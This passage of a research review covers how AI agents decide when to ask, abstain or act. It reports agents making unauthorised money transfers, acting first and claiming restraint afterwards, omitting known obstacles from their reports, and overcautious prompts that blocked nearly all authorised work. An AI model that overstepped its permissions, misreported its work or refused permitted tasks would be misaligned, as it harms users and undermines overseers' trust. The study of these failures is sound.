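Early guesses may be part of the cause. In the mathematics and coding tasks, conversations averaged a score of 30.9 when the model first attempted an answer in the first fifth of the turns, and 64.4 when it first attempted one in the last fifth. Laban and colleagues suggest that a model that answers early fills the gaps with assumptions, then fails to drop them when the user contradicts them. This fits the earlier finding that a model is more likely to keep a first answer it can see. But the models chose when to answer, so the conversations with late attempts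 may have involved easier problems.

Repeating the user's details helped. The table shows average scores on four of the tasks:

| Model | Whole instruction | Split over turns | Split, with all details so far repeated each turn | Split, with all details repeated once at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 86.8 | 50.4 | 61.8 | 66.5 |
| GPT-4o | 93.0 | 59.1 | 65.3 | 76.6 |

The repetition at the end closed about half of the gap, although it also gave the models an extra attempt. Laban and colleagues consider the repetition unrealistic because a chatbot can't tell which turn will be the user's last. But an agent that defers its answer decides when to stop asking, so it can gather the facts into one list just before it answers.

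The simulated user in these tests supplied the details whether or not the model asked for them. The results therefore measure the harm from spreading information over several turns and guessing before it has all arrived, which isn't quite the same as the harm from asking questions. The harm might be much smaller for an agent that asks instead of guessing.

Other work finds similar drops in different settings, with different explanations:

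- *ThReadMed-QA* (2026) uses real patients' questions and their follow-ups. GPT-5's score fell from 75.2 on the opening question to 59.0 on the next, and GPT-4o's from 58.2 to 50.2. Follow-up questions may also be harder than opening ones.
- In *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026), a program had to meet new requirements over eight turns. Depending on the model, 40% to 73% of the tasks lost behaviour that had been correct earlier.
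- Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, argue that models misjudge what the user intends and don't lack the ability to do the task. They report a method that reduces the loss considerably.

Systems that look things up can still perform worse when a question is spread over several turns. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested retrieval systems on questions that a user revealed bit by bit. Some did worse as soon as the question took the form of conversational clues, and others found the right evidence but failed to use it in later turns. But at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance, and for some retrieval methods, consolidating the conversation recovered the whole loss.

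### Rewarding a model for waiting

If early guesses cause the damage, training could reward models for not guessing. In *Mitigating Lost in Multi-turn Conversation via Curriculum RL*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained small models on mathematics and coding problems split into pieces. In most conversations, the user eventually revealed every piece and the model earned a reward for a correct final answer. In the rest, the user withheld some pieces and the model earned a reward for writing "Abstain". The conversations started short and grew longer as the model improved.

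Before training, Qwen3-8B's score on instructions split across turns was 62.6% of its score when it received the same pieces together. Training raised this to 75.1%. Its scores on the combined instructions hardly changed, so the improvement came from handling the conversation better. When pieces were missing, the model abstained in 73.4% of cases after training, up from 33.5%.

The balance between the two rewards turned out to be delicate. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, the researchers varied the share of training conversations that rewarded abstention:

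| Share rewarding abstention | Split score relative to combined score | Abstained when pieces were missing |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 58.8% | 23.0% |
| 0% | 64.3% | 17.4% |
| 10% | 71.9% | 68.4% |
| 20% | 70.8% | 69.5% |
| 30% | 62.6% | 72.8% |
| 50% | 27.4% | 92.8% |

Rewarding only right answers made the model slightly less likely to abstain than before training. Adding a small share of rewards for abstaining improved both measures. A large share gave the model the highest abstention score, but it abstained on almost everything, including problems it had the information to solve.

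This training teaches a model to wait but not what to ask, because the model gets the next detail whatever it writes. In a consultation, if an agent says only that it lacks information, the patient has to guess what is missing.

### Do models ask for enough?

*Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) separates asking from answering. Its test suite, MT-InfoSeek, has 5,251 problems from mathematics, logic, biology, medicine and a guessing game. In all but the guessing game, the researchers know exactly which facts are missing and how many of them the model needs, a number called k.

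Suppose an animal can swim and could be a shark, a dolphin, a penguin or a turtle. Knowing whether it has gills, lays eggs and has feathers is enough to tell which it is, so k is 3. A lucky agent may need fewer questions. The question about gills is enough to identify a shark, but identifying a turtle takes all three.

The main measure, final sufficiency, is whether the facts the model collected determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives. Accuracy doesn't measure this, because a model may guess well. In MediQ, a 30-billion-parameter model picks the right option in roughly 60% to 70% of cases from the starting information alone. To make guessing less useful, Huang and colleagues give models the same starting facts several times, with a different correct answer each time.

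On the logic problems, models almost always recognised that something was missing, judging a problem complete only 0.6% of the time. But when two facts were missing, they underestimated the number more than four times as often as they overestimated it. No model picked the right pair in more than 40% of these problems, or the right three in more than 20% of problems that needed three. Telling the models how many facts were missing helped only a little.

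Models then often stopped before they had enough facts. This was the main cause of failure on the logic problems, since models could answer correctly when they received all the missing facts. Across models, the correlation between taking more turns and gathering enough facts rose from 0.19 to 0.66 as more facts were missing. Some of that increase is unavoidable, because one question can't collect three facts. Still, a low average number of turns may be a sign of giving up early.

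For 12 of 14 models, a poor first question did little harm if the second uncovered a needed fact. These conversations scored within 5 percentage points of those that started well. Spreading a fixed number of questions over several turns often worked better than asking them all at once, because each reply could guide the next question. In mathematics, however, models limited to one question per turn often stopped too early and guessed.

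The order of questions matters when one reply determines what to ask next. In an example on Huang and colleagues' project page, a patient has arm pain, and asking about clicking fingers makes sense only after the patient says the pain is worst in the hand. On problems built from such diagnostic pathways, models that asked in the wrong order were less accurate even when they eventually collected every necessary fact.

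Good questions don't guarantee a good answer either. In the guessing game, several models received the same completed list of questions and replies, and some identified the object far more reliably than others. If a model won't make full use of the reply, another turn may be worth less than Good's formula suggests.

MT-InfoSeek treats all questions as equally burdensome, but Huang and colleagues note that real questions differ in effort, delay, invasiveness and risk. The smallest set of questions might therefore not be the best one, since three easy questions can burden a patient less than one scan.

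### Diagnosing too early or not at all

Psychiatrists often have to wait for evidence, because few laboratory tests can settle a diagnosis. In *Ask Before You Diagnose*, Presacan, Grama and colleagues (2026) built a test called Safe-Psych using 1,048 real case notes from a Romanian hospital. Each note has up to five sections, starting with the patient's symptoms, followed by psychiatric history and examinations. Psychiatrists marked the first section at which there was enough evidence for a diagnosis, or judged the whole note insufficient.

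A model reads the first section of a case and can then diagnose, request the next section or abstain. If it diagnoses, the case ends.

Without instructions to ask or abstain, most of the nine models diagnosed too early. When the first section wasn't enough, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mistral 3.1 24B requested more information over half the time, GPT-5.4 about a quarter of the time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash less than 10% of the time. Diagnoses made before the psychiatrists' mark were less accurate than those made on time. This comparison may exaggerate the benefit of waiting, because a diagnosis can't be premature when the first section already gives a clear picture, and such cases are probably easier.

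Instructing the models to diagnose only with sufficient evidence reduced early diagnoses, but many cases then ended without a diagnosis. The same trade-off appeared when models received the complete note and were allowed to abstain. Most models still diagnosed more than 60% of the cases in which the psychiatrists considered the evidence insufficient, and Gemma 3 27B diagnosed over 90%. Mistral abstained more often on these cases, but also on nearly 60% of those with sufficient evidence.

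Only about 9% of the notes were insufficient, so in 100 typical cases Mistral would withhold more than 50 diagnoses that the psychiatrists thought possible and avoid at most nine that they thought unsupported. That could be reasonable if a wrong diagnosis did enormous harm. Otherwise the prompt mostly replaces one kind of error with another. The models' rates on the insufficient notes are also uncertain because there were so few of them.

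Any request brings the next section, so Presacan and colleagues test when a model asks but not what it asks for. They also count a diagnosis as premature even if every later section would have confirmed it. By Good's measure, those sections would have had no value to a model that could already tell they wouldn't change its decision.

### Drawing accuracy against turns

The average number of turns isn't enough to rank systems, because an agent that diagnoses every patient after one question has a low average but may be wrong most of the time. The average also doesn't show how questions are distributed across cases. If half the cases are hard, an agent that asks every patient five questions has the same average as an agent that asks one question in easy cases and nine in hard ones.

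A fairer comparison plots accuracy against the average number of turns. Researchers can draw this plot from long consultations in which the system gives a diagnosis after every reply. Each setting of the stopping rule, such as a threshold of 0.5 or 0.95, gives one point on the system's curve. A system is better if its curve is higher at the same number of turns. KnowGuard's comparison with Scale Rating, for example, is informative because the two took almost the same number of turns.

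If two curves cross, the choice depends on the cost of a turn. Suppose a right answer scores 1 and a wrong one scores −4. Each percentage point of accuracy then adds 0.05 to the average score of a system that always answers. If accuracy rises from 64% after two questions to 70% after five and 71% after ten, the first three extra questions add an average of 0.10 each and the next five add 0.01 each. At a cost of 0.05 per turn, the system should stop after five questions.

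For systems that can decline, the vertical axis should instead show the average value per case, including the cases they decline.

The graph also needs a line for the simplest rule, which is to stop after a fixed number of questions. Liu, Qu and colleagues include this line in their CaRT tests. The untrained model, and one with ordinary training on when to stop, did about as well as a fixed number of questions with the same average length, and did worse on unfamiliar dermatology cases. The models' choice of when to stop therefore added nothing, which average turns alone would not have shown.

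### Four ways to stop

| Rule | The agent stops asking when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Turn limit | It has asked a set number of questions | Easy and hard cases get the same number |
| Confidence threshold | Its confidence is high enough | It may stop while a valuable question remains |
| Expected information gain | No question would reduce uncertainty enough | It may pay for replies that can't change the decision |
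| Learned policy | A trained model predicts that it has enough | It may not work on new kinds of case |

A turn limit doesn't depend on an estimate of confidence, so overconfidence can't affect it. It is also the only one of the four that guarantees the questions will end, so it is a useful backup for the others.

A confidence threshold correctly separates answering from declining, but whether to ask depends on how much a question could change the model's confidence. Suppose the doctor model has a probability of 0.82 of being right. That is above the threshold of 0.8, so it answers, which is worth 0.82 − 0.72 = 0.10. But if one question could move the probability to 0.98 or 0.66 with equal chance, asking first would be worth 0.45 on average, because the model would answer at 0.98 and decline at 0.66. The threshold rule therefore gives up 0.35 to save one turn. If the probability is instead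 0.7 and no available question can help, the rule keeps the agent asking when it should decline.

Expected information gain, which MedKGI uses to choose symptoms, accounts for possible replies, but it measures how much they would reduce uncertainty, not how much they would improve the agent's decision. The question that could move the probability from 0.7 to 0.79 or 0.61 reduces uncertainty a little, but the agent would decline after either reply. In MT-InfoSeek's guessing game, models that asked more informative questions were generally more accurate, but some models whose questions were equally informative differed substantially in accuracy.

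A learned policy can in principle take all of this into account. To train one, Liu, Qu and colleagues simulated consultations and measured how often another model could make the right diagnosis after each reply. They looked for replies that raised this success rate by at least 50%. For each, they copied the conversation but changed the last question so that the success rate afterward was below 30%. The trained model learned to stop in the original and continue in the copy. Because the two differ only in the last exchange, it couldn't just learn to stop when a conversation got long, as the model with ordinary training had. The researchers also added written reasons for each decision.

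CaRT beat asking a fixed number of questions on both familiar cases and dermatology, though by less on dermatology. Adding a confidence estimate slightly improved simpler versions of CaRT but did not significantly improve the full method, which suggests that the training already provides most of the benefit of a confidence score.

The written reasons are harder to assess. On 102 conversations, half with enough information and half without, the version trained without reasons made the right choice 84.9% of the time and the full version only 66.3%. The researchers suspect that the version without reasons fitted these familiar cases too closely, and a test of the models' internal representations favoured the full version. That test used only about 30 conversations, so the question remains open. What counts as enough information in CaRT also depends on the model that made the diagnoses, Llama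 3.1 8B. A stronger model might need fewer facts, or use facts that Llama couldn't.

A learned policy can also work within a single response. Davidov and colleagues trained a probe on a model's hidden states to predict whether its final answer would be right, and used the prediction to decide when to cut its reasoning short. Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, solved 16% of a set of olympiad problems. When it used the probe to decline 90% of them, it got 64% of the rest right. The best alternatives, which decided at a fixed point, reached 34%. In mathematics, though, stopping a line of reasoning wastes only computation, while an agent that ends a consultation too soon may never learn that the patient takes tablets.

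### What developers tell their models

Some of the documents AI companies publish about how their models should behave cover asking the user for clarification. In the October 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI (2025) gives the example of an assistant that is told to "clean up my desktop" and deletes all the files. To avoid such mistakes, the assistant should identify which actions depend on assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions "as appropriate". An earlier version had a related guideline, to state assumptions and ask clarifying questions when appropriate, according to the blogger thezvi's summary in *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*.

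Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) generally favours good judgement over strict rules and decision procedures. Applied to asking questions, this approach would let the model judge whether each question is worth another turn, with no fixed threshold or number of turns.

OpenAI's word "appropriate" leaves the same judgement open, but the value of information makes it more definite. Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the user wants the files deleted. Doing the right thing is worth 1, and asking would settle the matter but subtract 0.1. If wrongly deleting the files is worth −100, going ahead is worth 0.95 − 5 = −4.05 and asking first is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9, so the assistant should ask. If the files go to a recycle bin and a mistake is worth only −0.5, going ahead is worth 0.95 − 0.025 = 0.925, which is more than asking. The assistant should then move the files without asking and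 tell the user where they are.

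## Do agents working on the web and in software stop in time?

Agents on the web usually stop too late. *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026) tested 13 agent systems on more than 28,000 tasks, some of them impossible. On the web tasks, the strongest system without extra help declined 83.2% of the impossible ones within ten turns, but only 26.7% at the first chance.

In many of these tasks the agent has to investigate, because nothing is wrong with the request itself. When a dog owner asks for a dose that depends on weight but doesn't give the dog's weight, a careful model can notice the gap before acting. But a request to buy a particular kettle can be complete and sensible, and the agent can only find out that the shop doesn't sell it by looking. The same is true of an instruction to edit a file that someone has deleted.

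### One shopping task, three endings

Suppose a user asks for a red kettle with a temperature display for under $30. The shop has three red kettles under $30, but none has a display.

- **Timely abstention:** the agent searches, opens the three product pages and reports that none of the kettles has a display.
- **Late abstention:** it rewords the search six more times, sees the same three kettles each time and then gives the same report.
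- **No abstention:** it buys a kettle without a display, or keeps searching until it runs out of turns.

The late report is as accurate as the timely one, but the user has waited longer for it, and the agent could have bought the wrong kettle on any of the extra turns.

An agent sometimes needs more than one failed search before it has good reason to decline. Suppose a shop has a 90% chance of selling the kettle, and a search finds it 90% of the time if it is there. By the earlier formula for unsuccessful searches, one failure leaves a 47% chance that the shop has it, which is too high to give up. A second failure lowers it to 8%, as long as the second search works differently, for example by filtering on colour and price.

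Luo and colleagues adapted existing tests, including a simulated online shop and a set of command-line tasks. In some cases the instruction was vague or rested on a false premise. In others the environment lacked a product or something else the task required.

Their method, CONVOLVE, turns 20 past runs into written rules about when to stop. A rule for the kettle might tell the agent to decline once two different searches have found no product that meets every requirement. The two recall figures show how the timing changed on the web tasks:

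| System | Declined at the first chance | Declined later, within ten turns | Didn't decline within ten turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest baseline | 26.7% | 56.5% | 16.8% |
| With CONVOLVE | 57.4% | 42.6% | 0% |

CONVOLVE more than doubled timely abstention, though more than two fifths of the impossible tasks still ended late.

These figures cover only impossible tasks. An agent that immediately declined every request would score 100% on both measures, so the rules are useful only if the agent still completes possible tasks, such as buying a kettle that the shop has in stock.

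Written instructions can easily make an agent stop when it should continue. In *Designing for Doubt*, Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian (2026) gave GPT-4o a prompt telling it when to pause before acting. The number of explicitly authorised tasks it completed fell from 19 of 24 to one. Rules drawn from real runs may be more precise than general advice to be cautious, but they also need to be tested on authorised tasks.

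### Testing both versions of a task

*AGENTABSTAIN* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) builds that check into its benchmark, which has 263 pairs of tasks in 42 simulated environments. The two tasks in a pair are the same except for one detail of the instruction, the environment or the tools. The agent should carry out the first task, but the changed detail in the second gives it a reason to refuse or ask for clarification.

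One task asks for a briefing based on the approved 2024 draft of a policy. In the altered task, the file's data lists the 2024 version as approved, but the official registry lists the 2025 version. The agent can discover the conflict only by checking both.

An agent passes a pair only if it handles both versions correctly, so an agent that always acts scores zero, as does one that always refuses. Acting at random would score at most 25%. The 17 models averaged 45.7%, and the best two were practically tied:

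| Model | Acted when it should | Abstained when it should | Passed both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 90.5% | 65.4% | 59.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 76.5% | 79.0% | 59.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 91.7% | 43.6% | 39.7% |
| Average of 17 models | 80.6% | 59.1% | 45.7% |

For each of the three models, the last figure is within about a point of the product of the other two. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.905 × 0.654 = 0.59. We would expect this if a model's ability to do a task had no bearing on whether it recognises the version it shouldn't do. Liu and colleagues found the same pattern in individual pairs, where the correlation between the two results averaged −0.10.

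All 17 models are older than the strongest models of late 2026, and each attempted each task only once. Language models wrote the tasks and environments, but three human annotators each judged at least 94 of 100 sampled pairs to be well designed.

Agents' pass rates depended more on the kind of problem than on when it became visible. Agents passed 67% of the pairs in which they lacked a necessary tool, but only 28% of those with conflicting evidence. Pass rates did not differ significantly between problems an agent could see from the start and problems it had to discover by using its tools.

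In 74% of the failures where agents had to discover the reason to stop, that reason had already appeared in a tool's output, and the agent went ahead anyway. The agent may have overlooked the information or failed to see what followed from it, and more searching wouldn't fix either problem.

### Looking is different from acting

AgentAbstain sorts its 541 tools by what they do. Some look things up, some verify that a condition holds, and 176 commit, meaning that they change something, such as by sending an email or deleting a file. An agent that cancels the wrong flight loses the seat, whereas looking up the wrong flight only wastes a step.

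The order of the steps can matter as much as the decision to stop. In one task, the user wants to cancel a flight and rebook, but the rebooking instructions contradict each other. Seven models pointed out the contradiction only after they had cancelled the flight, which left the user with no reservation.

A better agent would read all the instructions and check for seats before cancelling anything. But someone else could still take the last seat between the check and the cancellation, so the safest order, if the airline allows it, is to book the new seat before cancelling the old one.

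Liu and colleagues use the term "post-hoc abstention" for cases where an agent takes the critical action and then says that it is holding back. This happened in 115 runs, or 2.6% of those in which the agent should have abstained. The rate was higher on tasks that involve changing something, at about 4% (98 of roughly 2,200 runs), and GPT-5.1 reached 10.1% on these tasks.

Other failures were more blatant. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 made unauthorised transfers of $500 after acknowledging that the verification tool was missing. Three models tried to send $5 million and failed only because the simulated account's balance was too low.

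Models were no more careful when a mistake would change something. They abstained correctly in 58.5% of the tasks that called for a change and 61.8% of those that asked only for information. Under the earlier threshold rule, they should have abstained more readily when a mistake would do more harm.

Some developers now describe this distinction as part of how their models work. OpenAI writes that GPT-6 Astra asks a question when the answer could change the outcome. In Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, the model can continue work that doesn't depend on the reply, so asking causes less delay. If the user doesn't respond, it makes sensible assumptions about minor matters but waits before making consequential decisions.

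### Putting the check outside the model

A developer can also avoid relying on the model to stop itself. Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian put a checkpoint between the model and its tools, so that ordinary software inspects each call before it takes effect. Suppose a user tells an agent to "give Sarah a bonus". The checkpoint goes through three steps:

1. It checks that the call contains every required field, such as the employee's identifier and the amount.
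2. It checks that the current state of the system is what the agent assumes, retrying up to five times.
3. A separate model reads the conversation and judges whether the user has explicitly approved this action.

If a check fails, the software blocks the call and reports which condition was not met. The agent can then ask for the missing detail, check the state again or hand the task to a person. In this report's terms, the agent defers when it does any of these, and it declines only if nothing resolves the problem.

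The researchers tested this on 120 hazardous scenarios, in which the agent lacked something it needed before acting, and the 24 authorised ones. The table shows the share of hazardous scenarios in which the agent held back, followed by the share of authorised tasks it completed:

| Model | No policy | Written policy in the prompt | Checkpoint |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 53.3%, 79.2% | 83.3%, 4.2% | 90.0%, 91.7% |
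| Claude Opus 4.6 | 61.7%, 29.2% | 75.8%, 8.3% | 90.0%, 79.2% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 80.0%, 45.8% | 81.7%, 62.5% | 90.8%, 91.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 50.8%, 91.7% | 63.3%, 83.3% | 87.5%, 75.0% |

All seven models in the study did best on hazardous scenarios with the checkpoint. GPT-4o and Claude also completed far more authorised tasks with it than with the written policy, under which they kept asking for confirmation the user had already given. Llama became much safer with the checkpoint but completed somewhat less useful work.

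However, the test favours the checkpoint. The researchers used the same three kinds of gap to write the hazardous scenarios and to design the checks, so the checks looked for exactly the problems they had planted. They also expanded all 144 scenarios from 24 originals, so the set is less varied than 144 independently written scenarios would be.

A checkpoint wouldn't solve the kettle problem either. If a display were a required field, the checkpoint could block the purchase of a kettle without one, but it wouldn't stop the agent from continuing a hopeless search.

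Ojewale and Venkatasubramanian blame much of the problem on how developers evaluate agents. Most benchmarks reward finished tasks, so an agent that guesses a missing record number and happens to be right gets full marks. They also cite a finding that tests of web agents give zero points both for abstaining and for leaking someone's credit card details.

### When can an investigator close the case?

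An agent may also have to decide whether the evidence establishes a conclusion. For example, a small plane twice failed to climb, then hit trees on its third take-off. A later test showed weak compression in one engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. Official investigators concluded that the engine had lost some power for undetermined reasons.

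In *Not Until the Evidence Says So*, Bi, Wang and Ma (2026) gave this case to three models. The untrained model treated the cylinder reading as proof of engine failure and closed the case. Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise reason could not be determined, but also closed the case. A small model trained on investigations left it open because the unsupervised test didn't establish what had happened during the flight.

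The full dataset has 731 cases, drawn from transport accidents, chemical incidents, vehicle defects and server failures. The agent sees a few pieces of evidence and a list of neutral titles for the rest, usually more than a hundred items. It can request up to 12 items per turn for 15 turns. It must then either name a cause and close the case, or leave the case open and say what evidence is missing.

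Gemini named the right cause in 84% of the test cases. But it also settled on a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports had left undetermined. A judge model found that 91% of its answers presented something as established when the evidence only suggested it. Another judge put this at 55%, so the exact rate is uncertain. Both judges found far less overstatement in the trained models.

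Bi and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model first on example investigations, then with a reward for correctly closing a case or leaving it open. To test whether its decisions followed the evidence, they removed the items that supported the official conclusion. As a control, they removed the same number of other items.

| Model | Closed cases with a known cause | Left undetermined cases open | Closed after losing other evidence | Closed after losing key evidence |
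|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 81.2% | 18.7% | 92.8% | 87.0% |
| After examples | 44.9% | 93.5% | 52.2% | 26.1% |
| After reward | 81.2% | 85.4% | 76.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100% | 58.5% | 100% | 92.8% |

Learning from examples made the model too cautious, and it left more than half of the solvable cases open. The reward corrected much of this, but it also made the model's decisions depend less on the evidence. The model now closed 60.9% of the cases whose key evidence was missing. The size of this effect is uncertain because the test has only 23 cases, and the remaining evidence in some of them may still have supported the conclusion.

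The last two columns matter because a model could score well without reading the evidence. Most of the US aviation and vehicle-defect cases were undetermined, while most cases from the other investigation boards had a known cause. A rule that looked only at where a case came from would average 83.0% across undetermined and known-cause cases, almost the same as the trained model's 83.3%. Within each source, that rule can score only 50%, but the trained model scored 74.1%, so it had learned to use more than the source of the case.

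The agent's behavior was sensitive to the choice of reward. When Bi and colleagues also rewarded the quality of every conclusion, as rated by a judge model, the agent closed only 17.4% of the cases with a known cause. Training on single unanswerable questions transferred poorly to investigations. A model trained that way ended 44% of its investigations without stating whether the case was closed.

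### Stopping too soon and searching too long

Agents that move through a physical space face the same decision. In embodied question answering, a robot explores a home, usually a simulated one, and answers questions from what its camera sees. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't Know"* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks whether the bathroom floor is wet. The agent hasn't been to the bathroom but replies that the floor is dry, and the user could slip.

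In this case the agent should go and look. But if the user asks about "the pillow" in a house full of pillows, the agent can't find out which one they mean by exploring. Such questions are common. When Wu and colleagues had 50 people write 500 questions for a household robot, 32.4% lacked necessary context.

The researchers then paired 1,636 questions that an agent shouldn't answer with 1,636 that it could. Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best of six models, abstained on 42.79% of the first group, while humans abstained on 91.17%. The model abstained on 86.30% of questions when the information was unavailable, but on only 4.40% when the question could refer to several objects.

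Defective questions also disrupted the search. An agent running GPT-4o reached the intended place in 77.17% of cases with clear questions and 61.41% with defective ones, and it processed 43% more camera frames when the questions were defective. The average path grew by only 7%, because 40 of 100 successful searches became shorter, nearly offsetting the 44 that became longer. Wu and colleagues show examples of one agent stopping before it had seen enough and another continuing to explore unnecessarily.

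Some of the shorter paths may have been sensible, though. If the user hasn't said which pillow they mean, the agent should stop early and ask. It's impossible to tell from path length alone whether an agent stopped for that reason or gave up too soon.

Prompts didn't improve the agents' judgement. With detailed instructions about when to abstain, one exploring agent abstained on 99.46% of defective questions, up from 27.17%. But it also abstained on almost all the clear ones, and its score for correct answers fell from 51.80% to 23.60%.

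Fine-tuning taught the model which questions sound unanswerable, which made it seem much better at abstaining. Its abstention rate stayed at exactly 83.27% when the researchers replaced its camera images with random ones. A simple classifier that saw only the words of the question did slightly better, at 85.07%. A robot that abstains for this reason may decline to answer before it has looked, even when the answer is in the next room.

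### Obstacles the user never hears about

Finding a gap is of little use if the agent doesn't report it. In 17.8% of the AgentAbstain runs that called for abstention, the agent withheld the critical action without clearly refusing or asking a question. Silently withholding a transfer does less harm than making a wrong one, but the user may assume that the money is on its way.

A vague report is only a little better. If a report on the plane crash says only that "more information is needed", an investigator doesn't know to look for the missing maintenance records. The model that Bi and colleagues trained on examples named the specific missing evidence in only 32% of the cases it left open. Gemini was much better at this, although it closed too many cases.

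Stronger models don't necessarily report obstacles more reliably. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) states that the two new models failed more often than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. The accompanying safety document, as quoted in Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), specifies "known obstacles", so the models had noticed the obstacles but left them out when they described their work. On most of OpenAI's other alignment tests, the new models did about as well as GPT-6 Astra.

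OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) has a section headed "Blocker Deception", which suggests an intention to mislead. A model could also fail to mention an obstacle because it summarises a long task badly. Either way, a user who receives a sales report without being told that the March file was missing will probably assume the total is complete.

OpenAI found that additional instructions in Codex substantially reduced the omissions. Developers could also check for omissions without relying on the model's account, because a missing file normally leaves an error in the record of the agent's tool calls. Before the user sees the final message, software could compare it with that record and add any unresolved errors it leaves out.

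## Can self-assessment and investigation be combined?

An agent can use self-assessment to decide when to investigate. KnowGuard searches in every round, even when the doctor model already knows the diagnosis. A combined agent first drafts an answer and rates its confidence, then takes these steps:

1. If its confidence is above the threshold, it answers.
2. If not, it gathers evidence by searching, asking the user or asking itself further questions.
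3. It discards evidence that is unreliable or has no bearing on the answer.
4. It judges the answer again, then answers, keeps investigating or declines. A limit on the number of rounds makes sure that it stops.

Investigating only when the model's confidence is low saves effort on easy questions, but it can't correct a wrong answer that the model is sure of. Suppose a model gets 30 of 100 questions wrong, with low confidence on 20 of those and high confidence on the other 10. The agent would not investigate the 10 confident mistakes, so they would remain even if its investigations were perfect. An agent that investigated every question would have a chance of finding them.

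The second judgement can also be wrong. Small models grew more confident in their wrong answers after a search, so asking a model how sure it is after searching may not be a strict enough test.

### Checking an answer about a picture

ReCoVERR, Srinivasan and colleagues' system for answering questions about images, uses a separate check for the second judgement. In one case, the model was asked what kind of person usually eats the food in a picture, and it answered "vegetarian" with a confidence of 0.57. That was too low for the system to answer outright, so it turned the answer into a statement and tried to confirm it.

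First, other vision models describe the image in general terms, with a caption, a list of objects and descriptions of regions. A language model then writes ten sub-questions, such as whether the picture shows any meat, and the original model answers them. Each reply has to pass two tests:

- **Reliability:** the model's confidence in the reply must be at least 1 minus the error limit, or 0.8 for a limit of 20%. The model was 0.86 confident that there was no meat.
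- **Relevance:** the system estimates how likely the statement is if the reply is true and how likely it is if the reply is false. The two estimates must differ by at least 0.2.

Finally, an entailment check estimates the probability that the statement follows from all the replies that passed. If the probability is at least 0.9, the system gives the answer. Otherwise it writes ten more sub-questions and tries again. It declines to answer if ten rounds pass without reaching that threshold.

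The system can only keep or withhold the model's first answer. In one example, the model said that a bus had the colours of the UK flag, but the answer to a sub-question showed that the bus was yellow and blue. The system declined to answer, although the new evidence pointed to Ukraine or Sweden.

The table shows coverage followed by the error rate among the questions answered, for two of the three models on a test that requires outside knowledge:

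| Model and error limit | Threshold only | With image descriptions | Full ReCoVERR |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5, 20% | 59.3%, 16.5% | 61.8%, 17.3% | 72.7%, 19.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5, 10% | 25.1%, 8.2% | 30.0%, 9.6% | 45.4%, 11.3% |
| BLIP2, 10% | 3.8%, 6.1% | 23.5%, 13.8% | 26.0%, 14.3% |

BLIP2's coverage rose by 22.2 percentage points, but 19.7 of those came from the general descriptions supplied at the start. The sub-questions added only 2.5 points, and the error rate went well over the limit. For LLaVA-1.5 with the 20% limit, the descriptions accounted for 2.5 of the 13.4 points gained, so most of the gain came from the sub-questions.

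LLaVA-1.5 stayed within the 20% limit partly because its error rate with the threshold alone was only 16.5%. Per 1,000 questions, it answered 593 with the threshold alone and got 98 wrong. With ReCoVERR, it answered 727 and got 142 wrong, an error rate of 19.5%. About a third of the extra answers (44 of 134) were therefore wrong, while Srinivasan and colleagues were aiming for at most a fifth. With the earlier payoffs of 1 for a right answer and −4 for a wrong one, the extra answers would lower the total score by 86 points.

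The method did better with the 10% limit, where about 15% of LLaVA-1.5's extra answers were wrong. That is still above the limit, but it shows that the method can use the evidence to find mostly correct answers among those a threshold would withhold.

The reliability test matters most. When the researchers accepted replies with a confidence of only 0.5, the error rate for a recalibrated version of BLIP2 rose from 16.1% to 28.4%. Dropping the relevance test made almost no difference to that model. ReCoVERR therefore depends on good calibration at every step. It can also ask the model up to 100 sub-questions before declining to answer.

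### Looking up terms after an abstention

Researchers at Microsoft and the Indian Institute of Technology Jammu applied a similar design to medical exams. In *Rethinking LLM Verification* (Ranjan, Tilaganji and colleagues, 2026), a model consults SNOMED CT only when it abstains. SNOMED CT is a standard medical ontology, a structured catalogue of concepts with definitions and synonyms.

The model first writes out its reasoning about a question without choosing an answer. It then uses only that reasoning to label each option separately as true, false or unknown. If it labels any option unknown, the system looks that option up in SNOMED CT, and the model labels all the options again.

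This raised the share of options that GPT-5.5 judged correctly from 92.0% to 96.2% on 1,000 medical exam questions from the MedReason dataset. Its accuracy on whole questions rose from 82.9% to 92.5%. The gains on options were smaller in the other tests, at 2.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-R1 on MedReason and between 1 and 2 points for both models on MedQA.

Less than half of the gain comes from options on which the model abstained. GPT-5.5 labelled 95 of the 3,996 options unknown. All 95 counted as wrong in the first stage, and the second stage got 64 of them (67%) right. But three quarters of all options are false, so labelling every unknown option false might have been right about 75% of the time, or less if the model tends to abstain on true options.

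Those 64 options add only 1.6 points to accuracy. The other 2.6 points must come from options that the model had already labelled true or false and then changed. It may have changed them because the second-stage prompt instructs it to compare all the options and states that exactly one is correct, although the paper describes the model as judging each option in isolation. A model that has labelled two options true can fix at least one mistake just by knowing that only one is correct, without any medical definitions.

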